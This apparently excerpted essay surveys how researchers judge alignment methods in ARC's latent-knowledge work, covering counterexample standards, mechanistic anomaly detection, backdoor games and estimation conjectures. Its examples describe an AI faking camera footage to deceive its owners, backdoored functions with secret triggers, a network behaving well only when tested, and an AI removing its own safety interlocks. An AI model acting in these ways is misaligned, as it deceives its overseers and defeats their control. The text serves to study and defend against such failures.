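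A ranking could still go badly wrong if it left out an important kind of failure. Someone who had never thought of a predictor that represents the room as atoms would see no difference between A and B. The builder-breaker game is a good way to find such cases, and Christiano and colleagues defend their work partly on these grounds. They write that knowing where a method could break down shows developers what to measure and watch for. Theory also gives developers alternatives if experiments show that their current method is failing. Christiano and colleagues expect a practical attempt at the problem to use many of the ideas in their report, even though none works in the worst case.

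The game and the ranking can therefore be used together. Breakers can look for failures regardless of how likely they are, and developers can then estimate each failure's likelihood before choosing a method. But if every method fails the strict standard, developers can't use it to choose between them. Christiano tentatively put the chance at 50% that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted researchers to pursue theory and empirical work at the same time.

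## Proposed standards between the conceivable and the likely

If every method fails the strict standard and nobody knows the probabilities that the likelihood standard needs, developers could use a rule somewhere between the two. Researchers have suggested several informally, often while answering questions about how they do research, but nobody has written one out in full. Each requires someone to judge which cases are too strange to count. It matters who makes that judgment, because a builder could use it to save almost any method and a breaker could use it to reject almost any.

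### Adding detail until a story contradicts itself

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he considers a failure story "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. The rule in the later report by Christiano and colleagues sets a similar bar, but the essay explains better how a story could fail to meet it.

He starts with a vague story and makes it more concrete. In one example, a planner like the SmartVault's picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the footage. The plan might fool people by changing some configuration files, which creates a security hole that nobody understands, and then sending an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The fake might score so well because the developers wanted a better computing cluster and the attacker corrupted the benchmarks that measure the cluster's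 performance. If nobody can fill in such details without contradicting the rest of the story or a known fact, the story fails.

Christiano's example of a story that did fail is the one about the AI that simulates atoms, including those of its own computer. He used it against imitative generalization, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand, find plausible and use to predict the data, such as the next part of a video. The hope is that people could use the same model to work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

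In the story, the AI can read the video data from the bits stored in a simulated computer inside its simulation. People can therefore predict the videos using the facts about atoms and a recipe for reading the bits, without knowing which atoms make up a diamond or a thief. Suppose the search scores a model by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. If a definition of "diamond" takes 1,000 bits to state, including it lowers the first term by about 1,000 bits and doesn't raise the second. The search therefore leaves the definition out, and people end up with a model that predicts the footage perfectly, but they can't use it to determine whether the diamond is safe.

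Christiano could repair the story because the failure didn't depend on the impossible part, the self-simulation. If the AI simulates only some of the atoms, a definition of "diamond" still takes 1,000 bits and doesn't improve any predictions. So a builder who finds a contradiction in a story should check whether the failure goes away when the breaker removes the contradiction.

One reader raised a different objection to the story, that people who can't predict the things they care about should notice this and could send the AI back to look for another model before they approve any plan. This objection is more useful than the one about self-simulation because it concerns the step from a bad model to a disaster. The breaker would have to explain why people went ahead, perhaps because every model they had the resources to find had the same defect.

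The procedure has no natural end, as Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, showed with a story that seems to defeat any method:

1. Developers train a model with some method.
2. They fail to consider some situation that could arise.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation they did consider and fails in this one.
4. The situation arises, and the model does something dangerous.

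Nothing in this story contradicts what we know about the world. Christiano replied that he would start from such a story but would then ask what about the rule of thumb and the situation led the model to kill people. He would push for more detail wherever the story seemed most doubtful. But a network might have a billion parameters, and he can't fill them in one at a time, so after a limited number of pushes he accepts that the story is plausible enough.

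Shah and Christiano agreed that applying this standard takes discretion, and Shah didn't think he could replicate Christiano's judgment. That is a serious weakness in a standard. If a contradiction in a counterexample appears only when the tenth detail is added, a researcher who stops after five will reject a method that a more patient colleague would keep. A breaker can exploit this by keeping the counterexample vague, and a builder can exploit it by always demanding more detail.

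### Naming the assumption that excludes a story

When a story survives this treatment and Christiano can't find a method that handles it, he sometimes excludes it anyway, provided he states an assumption about the world that the story violates and that he thinks makes alignment possible. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a comparable one. That assumption would exclude a story in which people build safe AI but lose out to a rival AI because its simple goals are easier to pursue than theirs.

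Under this rule a builder can exclude even a fairly likely story, but must state the exclusion openly. Christiano also wants researchers to be precise about why an unrealistic feature of a story "excuses egregious misalignment". He uses "egregious misalignment" to describe an AI that deceives people and resists correction. The fact that no AI simulates every atom doesn't excuse the misalignment, because the method also fails for an AI that simulates only some of them.

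A builder could still assume the very thing the proposal is meant to achieve. For the SmartVault, assuming that "training will find the honest reporter" would exclude every counterexample but teach the developers nothing. "Translating the predictor's concepts takes fewer than 100 million parameters" is a better assumption because it identifies what must be true for the complexity penalty to work, though it is hard to check. A builder might go further and assume that any predictor good enough to forecast footage of a room must keep track of ordinary objects, because recalculating them from physics each time would take too much computation. This could be false, but it would explain why translation is simple, and researchers could look for evidence about it in trained networks.

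Christiano expects most alignment methods to depend on something people have to measure, and he'd be thrilled if it were a clearly defined quantity. For example, theory might show that an aligned system costs only a limited amount more than an unaligned one, but whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much matters a great deal. A method might also require that models can learn some aspects of human preferences easily enough. He considers this kind of claim unusually easy to check, because if 2021 models could do a task, later ones probably can too.

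That reasoning works for abilities, which usually grow as models improve, but not for an assumption that the predictor's concepts resemble ours, because a more capable predictor might have stranger concepts. Developers would have to test such an assumption on each new model.

Another reader of the essay thought researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions. He suggested that they got this habit from machine learning, where people usually assume nothing about the function they want a network to learn. He had designed an AI with three safety interlocks, which limit its capabilities in specific ways so that people can keep control of it. He conceded that someone could always invent an unlikely story in which the design fails. In one, the AI considers actions that would remove its interlocks, and its predictor wrongly forecasts that the interlocks would stay in place and that these actions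 would lead to better results than any other plan. He proposed to assume that such a mistake is very improbable, and to support this assumption with simulations and experiments.

He asked whether an assumption of this kind was allowed. If it is, a builder can add "predictors like the breaker's are rare" to any proposal, and the rule turns into the likelihood standard. The rule would still have some value, since critics would at least know which claim to test. But an assumption about how networks work is more informative than one about how often they go wrong, because it also indicates when the method might stop working.

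A builder might instead exclude cases in which an honest translator would be too expensive to find. In 2022 people discussing the problem disagreed about what "arbitrarily complex" means for a direct translator. Suppose a predictor costs $100 million to train. If finding the translator costs another $5 million, translation is complicated but affordable, and developers can hope to train the two together for little more than the cost of training the predictor alone. If it costs another $10 billion, no competitive method could find it, so a counterexample built on that predictor would count equally against every method.

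It seems reasonable to set the second kind of case aside, but one participant warned against doing so silently. If some cases are impossible, researchers should restate the problem without them, since otherwise the goal shrinks to solving whatever is solvable. A builder may also be tempted to declare that honesty takes too much computation in the cases where their own method fails. To prevent this, the builder should have to prove that no translator could work with little computation, which is much harder than failing to find one.

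### A ladder with no firm line

Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his forecasts about AI, tried to place Christiano's rule among the alternatives. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he listed five conditions under which people might be satisfied with a method:

1. **Naive:** they can tell a story about how it works.
2. **Typical case:** they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
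3. **Worst case:** they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that it won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

He expected many AI companies to stop at the first step and the better ones to stop at the second, and he thought Christiano was on the third. Then he asked, "What counts as plausible?" A loose enough answer turns the third step into the fourth, and a strict enough one turns it into the second.

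Christiano replied that he didn't see much difference between the third and fourth steps. Plausibility is a spectrum, and he saw no need to draw a firm line. As the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. Researchers could then ask why failure stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument, which would take them to the fifth step.

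This is a good answer for somebody improving a method, who only needs to know what to fix next. It is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to use the method today. Two people could agree on how far-fetched the remaining failure is and still disagree about whether the method passes.

The number of premises matters even at the fifth step, which looks like the firmest. If an argument depends on 14 independent premises and each is 95% likely, the chance that they are all true is about 49%. So people at this step should also want few premises, as Yudkowsky does.

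Shah asked, more practically, how Christiano knows that a failure story is compelling enough to stop and look for a new method. His example was iterated amplification, which Christiano had worked on for years. In this method, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and a new AI learns to do what they did together. People had pointed out early on that this seemed unsuited to translating between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later reason for moving on was a more general form of the same objection, and he wanted to know what had changed.

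Christiano recalled discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning might happen within the question-and-answer process. Until mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental additions. He explained that so many parts of the method might have been broken that he couldn't give each the attention it deserved, and that he had also moved to more applied work for a while.

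He thought someone could always have told a story about how the method might fail. By his own rule, then, the method had been failing all along. His view had changed on which failure mattered and whether a small repair would fix it, and the plausibility rule settles neither question. A researcher who dropped every method at the first plausible story of failure would never find out which stories were serious.

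### Assuming the worst in only some respects

One can divide a counterexample's story into parts, make a definite assumption about some of them and let the others be as bad as possible, instead of asking how strange the whole story is. Some statistical methods work this way. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates how often a model is wrong on new data without knowing any of the right answers. It assumes that each input has three parts that are independent once you know the right answer, so that a misleading first part doesn't make the second or third more likely to mislead. It doesn't assume that the new data resembles the training data.

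A simplified version with three reporters shows how this can work. Each answers "safe" or "gone", each is as accurate on one as on the other, and they make their mistakes independently. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the first and second reporters agree on 74% of plans, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. That gives three equations with three unknowns, which developers can solve without looking inside the vault to find that the reporters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. With only two reporters, there would be one equation and two unknowns, so developers couldn't work out the accuracies.

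In a second solution, the reporters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Agreement alone can't distinguish reporters that are usually right from reporters that usually give the opposite of the truth. Steinhardt and Liang therefore also need the model to match the correct labels on average, which a small amount of labelled data can establish. They need more data when one answer is rare. If the diamond disappears in one plan in a million, developers would need many millions of plans to learn how accurate the reporters are on thefts.

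To test the method, they built images of handwritten digits in which the assumption was certain to hold. They made each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking a third of the pixels from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then distorted the brightness of another 10,000 and estimated the model's error on them without labels. The estimates were accurate even when the distortion was severe. When they used the same approach to train a new model, it did worse than the original on mildly distorted images but far better on badly distorted ones.

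They describe their theorem as a kind of contract, under which the true error is close to the estimate if the three parts are independent. The usual contract in machine learning is weaker, since it guarantees a similar error only if the new data resemble the old. But they call the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their work. One of them later said in an online discussion that such assumptions weren't really reasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice.

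For the SmartVault, the assumption would fail in the cases that matter. Suppose all three reporters are human simulators that each give the answer the footage suggests 95% of the time and deviate from it independently. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of plans, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 95%. If one plan in five swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, their real accuracy is 77%, and on the swaps themselves it is 5%. The 95% figure correctly measures how often the reporters match the footage, but the method uses it as a measure of how often they are right about the diamond.

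So partial specification is only as good as the choice of what to specify. A builder can assume away the whole difficulty and then truthfully claim to handle the worst case in every other respect. The approach is still better than a general appeal to plausibility, because we can tell which assumption failed here and that, to repair it, developers would need reporters that don't all depend on the camera.

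### Allowing a small share of failures

One possible standard for ELK would accept a method if it gives an honest reporter in all but a small share of cases. Companies that run websites often set a similar standard when they promise that 99% of requests will get a reply within a certain time. An average would hide the slow replies, and the slowest reply of the year might be due to a rare accident, such as a cut cable.

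The first thing to decide is what the cases are. They can't be plans, because a search can find the one plan in a million that fools the reporter. It makes more sense to count predictors, and to count a predictor as a failure if any plan in the search would fool its reporter. If δ is the share of failures we are willing to accept, the standard is:

Sum over predictors m of p(m) × (maximum of F(m, x) over the plans x in the search) ≤ δ

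The left side is the earlier formula for the risk from a search over plans. This rule is worst-case over plans and probabilistic over predictors, so it is also a kind of partial specification. When δ is zero, it excludes only predictors that training would never produce.

Even a modest δ is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a method fails for no more than 1% of predictors, developers would need 299 independent training runs without a failure, since a method that fails 1% of the time would succeed in all 299 about 5% of the time. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs. Nobody can afford to train the largest models that often. Developers would also have to recognize failures, which requires knowing the truth in cases where the reporter might be lying.

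Researchers could run the tests on small models, in situations where the answers are known. But then the result depends heavily on which models they include. If a method never fails on 1,000 small models and fails on 5 out of 10 large ones, its overall failure rate is about 0.5%. It would comfortably pass a 1% standard, even though it fails on half of the large models, which are the only ones likely to be dangerous.

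The standard also doesn't account for how bad the failures are. A method passes if it leads to disaster for 0.9% of predictors, but fails if it gives a harmless wrong answer for 2% of them. A slow reply from a website matters little, but a 1% chance of an AI that deceives its owners about something important may be far too high. Whoever chooses δ is therefore also deciding how much harm is acceptable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a larger δ.

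### One test case under two standards

The complexity penalty can illustrate how far these rules differ. In the invented example, it fails only for a predictor that represents the room as fields, because translating from fields takes 120 million parameters and simulating a person takes only 100 million. Suppose again that training produces such a predictor 1% of the time.

Under Christiano's plausibility rule, the builder can object that a computer can't simulate every field in a world that contains the computer. The breaker then revises the story so that the predictor uses fields only for what is inside the vault and rough concepts for everything else, and translation still takes 120 million parameters. The penalty then fails unless the builder finds another contradiction, though it passes under a rule that allows failure for 5% of predictors.

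The table shows how the two verdicts respond to new information.

| What researchers find out | Plausible until proven implausible | At most 5% of predictors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Reject | Accept |
| Training produces such predictors 20% of the time, not 1% | Reject | Reject |
| A predictor that uses fields for everything is impossible, but the repaired version isn't | Reject | Accept |
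| Translation can never take more parameters than simulating a person | Accept | Accept |

The rules disagree only when a failure is possible but rare. The first rule's result doesn't depend on an estimate of how rare the failure is, but the second rule's result would change if the true figure were 6%.

Stating the assumption could help both sides agree on when the penalty works, even if one calls that result a failure and the other a success. But unless they can tell whether a particular predictor satisfies the assumption, a developer still has to guess whether the reporter is honest.

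## Formal attempts to say which predictors can be handled

A developer who relies on the complexity penalty has to know how hard it is to translate the predictor's concepts into ours, but has no good way to check. In 2022 ARC turned to a method that needs no translation. ARC also began looking for mathematical conditions that would determine which predictors a method can handle, so that nobody would have to judge which ones are too strange to count as counterexamples.

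### Flagging an unusual reason

ARC calls the method mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano described it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), using the SmartVault again:

1. Collect cases in which the footage shows a diamond because the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that footage.
3. For each new plan that promises good footage, check whether the same explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

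Suppose the predictor simulates atoms. The picture usually stays the same from one frame to the next because the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that the usual explanation would fail even if the fake were a perfect replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

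Nobody has to work out which atoms make up a diamond, so a predictor that models the world in terms of fields is no longer enough for a counterexample, although it defeated the complexity penalty. The breaker now needs a predictor in which faked and genuine footage come about for the same reason, or one in which nobody can find the reasons or tell them apart.

Footage can look good for several reasons, and developers may not know which of them are bad. Christiano suggests preparing the training cases carefully enough that bad reasons account for less than a small share of them, say 1%. The developers then consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least 99% of the good footage. They treat a new plan as suspect if any such set fails to account for its footage. The shares below are invented.

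| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Share the other reasons account for | Flag a new plan that relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | No |
| A clever defense stops a thief | 9.5% | 90.5% | No |
| Someone fakes the footage | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes |

If clever defenses had made up only 0.5% of the training cases, the method would have flagged them too. Christiano considers this a serious problem, because people want a powerful AI for defenses they haven't seen before. He hopes to solve it with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A defense that really protects the diamond affects both sensors through a single fact, that the diamond is safe, while a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

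### Two reasons that nobody can tell apart

The method fails if a predictor produces the same footage for two different reasons and no efficient procedure can distinguish them. Christiano examined this possibility in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), and his best example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n, raises a to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes always pass, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

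A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So a prime and a Carmichael number give the same test result for different reasons.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good footage, primes to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Someone who checked random numbers would conclude that any number that passes is prime. But if they search for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, they may well find a Carmichael number.

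We can catch Carmichael numbers because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test repeatedly halves the exponent. If n is prime, the first remainder that isn't 1 must be n − 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, the exponents 560 and 280 both leave a remainder of 1, but 140 leaves 67, so 561 is not prime.

Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found tests like this in the 1970s. Christiano worries that gradient descent could similarly find a predictor that resembles the Fermat test while no training method finds the slightly more complicated procedure that would expose tampering. He would be more optimistic if someone found an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a correct one by adding a small amount of information, such as which parts of it to randomize. But such a method would have to rediscover what took people centuries to discover, without using any facts about numbers.

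He saw about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. But he knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. Even his primality example falls short, since good tests exist. He didn't estimate how often training would produce such a predictor. He conceded that a contrived example might interest only theorists, but ARC wanted worst-case solutions, for which "even exotic counterexamples are extremely valuable".

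This is stricter in one respect than ARC's original rule, which required the breaker to argue that the model knows its answer is wrong. A predictor like the Fermat test arguably doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the camera. Christiano accepts that one could therefore say the case isn't a failure to elicit latent knowledge, even though the AI would still have chosen a plan that was a disaster for its owners. But he doesn't want to dismiss the case for that reason while the word "knowledge" is so vague, because people could use it to hide any failure they don't understand.

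Such a predictor would also pose the same problem for every method that tries to get the answer from it, as would a translator that costs $10 billion to find. If no efficient procedure recognizes tampering, gradient descent can't learn an honest reporter, however strongly training rewards honesty, and interpretability can't efficiently read off the answer.

Christiano's fallback approaches therefore add assumptions. Developers might make the sensors so robust that an AI could fool them only by deliberately trying, and then look for signs of such an attempt in whatever proposes the AI's plans. Or they might assume that the AI has a mechanical understanding of what it predicts, and keep checking that it does. He suggests that the primality case may be possible only because being prime is like a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a robbery has many parts that affect one another.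 If someone could make this difference precise, it would be a principled reason to exclude the case.

### A game with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test problem because they give a model two clearly different reasons for its behavior, and it's easy to tell whether a detector works. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the problem into a game about functions that answer "yes" or "no":

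1. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy decides how likely each input is and picks an original function from some class.
2. Chance selects the trigger from among the inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

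The defender can read the function's complete description. If the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins, no matter what the attacker does, the class is defendable for that ε.

The attacker can't choose the trigger, because that would make the game hopeless for the defender. Suppose each function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that answers "yes" to it, then move the "yes" to another random input. With either function, the defender would see a single "yes" in a random place and a different random input, and could only guess which function it had. If the trigger is instead picked at random after the attacker commits to the original function, that function almost certainly answers "no" to it, so the backdoored function has to answer "yes". The defender can then reject any input that gets a "yes",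 and will rarely reject a random input to the original function.

This is a good example of taking one choice away from the breaker for a stated reason. The breaker still controls everything else, as under the strict standard.

The result then depends on how flexible the class is. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that answer "yes" only to numbers above some threshold can give either answer on a single number, but they can't answer "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. In a class with a high VC dimension, an attacker can often change one answer without changing the others.

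If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of losing is the VC dimension times ε (the fraction of answers the backdoor changes), up to a constant factor and never more than one half. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion, this is around one in a million. If the backdoor instead changes one answer in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guess at random.

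The defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers, learns a new function from it, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the original function's answer.

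The general version of this strategy takes far too long to run. But some classes of functions are efficiently learnable, which means that a reasonably fast algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, will probably return a nearly correct copy, however the inputs are distributed. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class is also efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor affects few enough inputs.

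Defending against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, with an answer at the end of each path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint that is 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers involves a very deep endpoint, in either the original tree or the altered one. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can therefore check how deep an input's path goes, without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

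For general circuits, meaning any reasonably small arrangement of logic gates, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing under standard cryptographic assumptions, because some of these circuits compute functions so scrambled that reading their description doesn't help. So in this game, the objection that no method could pass is correct if the attacker may use any such circuit and the defender sees only the finished function.

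### Learnable functions and trained networks

Learnability is a property of a class of functions, so the fact that gradient descent produced a network doesn't show that the network is learnable and therefore defendable. Any single network belongs to many classes, from the class containing only that network, which is trivially learnable, to the class of all networks of the same size, which is about as rich as general circuits. To draw reassurance from the theorem, a developer must first decide which other functions the network might have been, which again raises the question of which predictors are plausible.

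Efficient learnability is also a demanding condition, because the algorithm has to succeed for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, while gradient descent only has to work on the data it gets. A few scrambled functions that training would never find can make a whole class unlearnable, so a builder who had to prove learnability would lose for reasons that have little to do with trained networks.

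In another way, the condition is too weak for very large models, because an algorithm can count as efficient even if it needs an enormous number of examples. If a backdoor changes one answer in a billion, the defender's samples can contain only about 200 million examples each. If learning the network's behavior takes a trillion examples, a sample of that size would include about a thousand of the changed answers, and the defender might learn the backdoor along with everything else.

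"Learnable" is therefore a poor substitute for "what gradient descent produces", though it is a useful sufficient condition. The negative result is similarly limited. It shows that an attacker who can write the function by hand can insert an undetectable backdoor, but it gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find one.

### Explanations for outrageous coincidences

Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs explanations to exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it. Eric Neyman set out a precise version of this principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

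It concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would do so on average. The chance that none would is about one in 10^445.

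Some circuits do give none. One that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones, which is a very simple explanation. ARC conjectures that there is always an explanation of some kind. More exactly, it conjectures that some fast checking program exists for which:

- every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts
- for 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that the program accepts.

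The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, however strange, but lets the program make mistakes about some circuits without it. It needs this tolerance because, if the 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few computer scientists believe. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

The program must sometimes accept a circuit on the basis of likelihood. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20 with no visible pattern. There are then only about 1,000 different cases, and each has about a one in 1,000 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so there is a 37% chance that none does. Some circuits like this will have the property by chance, and the program has to accept them. It will therefore also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

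In a comment, Jacob Hilton of ARC explained how strange a fact has to be before it needs an explanation. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each possibility should happen 1% of the time, about ten of them will happen, and those ten need no explanation. The principle applies when such coincidences happen much more often than that.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reported that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, cites the Hadamard conjecture against the broader principle in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this simple statement about grids of 1s and −1s to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi found this an awkward thing for a safety plan to depend on.

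ARC formulated its conjecture in 2023. Neyman wrote in a preface to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that ARC's confidence in its overall plan rests partly on the conjecture, though nobody at ARC had worked on it directly for a while. If the conjecture proved false for a relevant reason, ARC might change direction. If it proved true, developers would know that explanations exist for all these circuits but might still be unable to find them.

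### Estimates that match sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which it explained in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. Running it on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is hopeless if they are very rare. But if the developers understand the model well enough to see that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, they can estimate each chance separately and multiply them to get one in 10^18. This takes a few million runs in total, while counting catastrophes directly would take about 10^18.

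ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding a network's structure always allows an estimate of its average output at least as good as sampling. Under the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that works for every setting of the parameters, if it is given an explanation about as long as the list of parameters. If the estimator has time for N runs of the network, its squared error should be no larger than the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is the error expected from N random samples.

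To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. Unless the explanation gives a reason to expect 1 elsewhere, a mechanistic estimator would keep 0 as its estimate for the rest of the roughly one million inputs, giving an overall average of about 0.0001. This caution makes sense if the network might behave well only when someone is testing it.

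Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance and there is time for 10,000 runs, an estimator that always answered "zero" would meet the accuracy requirement. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The principle itself doesn't guarantee this.

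### Learning the explanation during training

The main form of the principle requires only that an explanation exists. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm has to find the explanation while the network trains. The second algorithm may observe the whole training process and take as long as training does, up to a constant factor.

| Formal statement | What it covers | Can the explanation be learned alongside the model? |
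|---|---|---|
| Backdoor game | Every function in a chosen class | No, the defender gets only the finished function |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Every reversible circuit with the unlikely property | It only has to exist |
| Matching sampling, main form | Every setting of a network's parameters | It only has to exist |
| Matching sampling, train and explain | Every training algorithm, on average over its random choices | Yes |

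The last version combines the two standards. For any one training algorithm, it averages the error over the networks that the algorithm might produce, weighted by how likely each is, as the likelihood standard does. But it has to hold for every training algorithm, including one designed to produce only predictors that reason in fields. The breaker can still choose a very strange predictor, provided it also supplies a process that finds the predictor and the builder can observe that process.

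Observing a network's training can reveal things that the finished network doesn't. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. That network looks like any other random network, so its parameters contain no short explanation of why its average is so unusual. An algorithm that observed the selection can report that the network is an extreme case, but the estimator has to use the report without being able to verify it. ARC accepts this because a solution to the "train and explain" version would already guarantee accuracy on average over training, even if nobody could check the explanation.

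But averaging gives up part of what made the strict standard attractive. If one training run in a million produces a dangerous network, an estimator could be badly wrong about that network and still have a low average error.

In 2022 Christiano wrote that it should be possible to explain a model's behavior from its weights "without reference to the training process". By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believed that it would need to monitor training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives a cryptographic reason, which is also why the defender loses against general circuits. If someone scrambled a network's weights well enough, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can exist in the weights even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

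So far ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. By 2026 it had an algorithm that beats sampling, on average, at estimating the output of simple networks with random weights, and it had launched a public contest to improve on its methods. For trained networks, it reported substantial progress in 2025 on the narrow case of a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Both kinds of network are very different from the predictors that builders and breakers argue about.

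ARC hopes to treat a strange network as a typical product of some unusual process. Its example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned without any human games. A short program could in principle reconstruct the whole network from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training, so such a program might be the right sort of explanation. ARC admits in its 2026 account that many of these thoughts are half-baked and that it doesn't yet fully understand even one interesting example.

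Mechanistic anomaly detection, the step that would catch the swapped diamond, is even less developed. According to the same account, nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models perform well. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* says there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

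### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's main objection is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation to find. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. They appear together because of American history, which nobody wants an explanation of the model to include. So ARC has to accept some facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a fact about the data, it would miss a model that behaves nicely only to gain power later. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts to accept, and he thought the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

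Matolcsi also worried that a procedure that looked for the best explanation would waste effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. The procedure might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of computation before it reached anything dangerous. To prevent this, the procedure would have to explain only what the model itself understands, and he doubted that this idea made sense.

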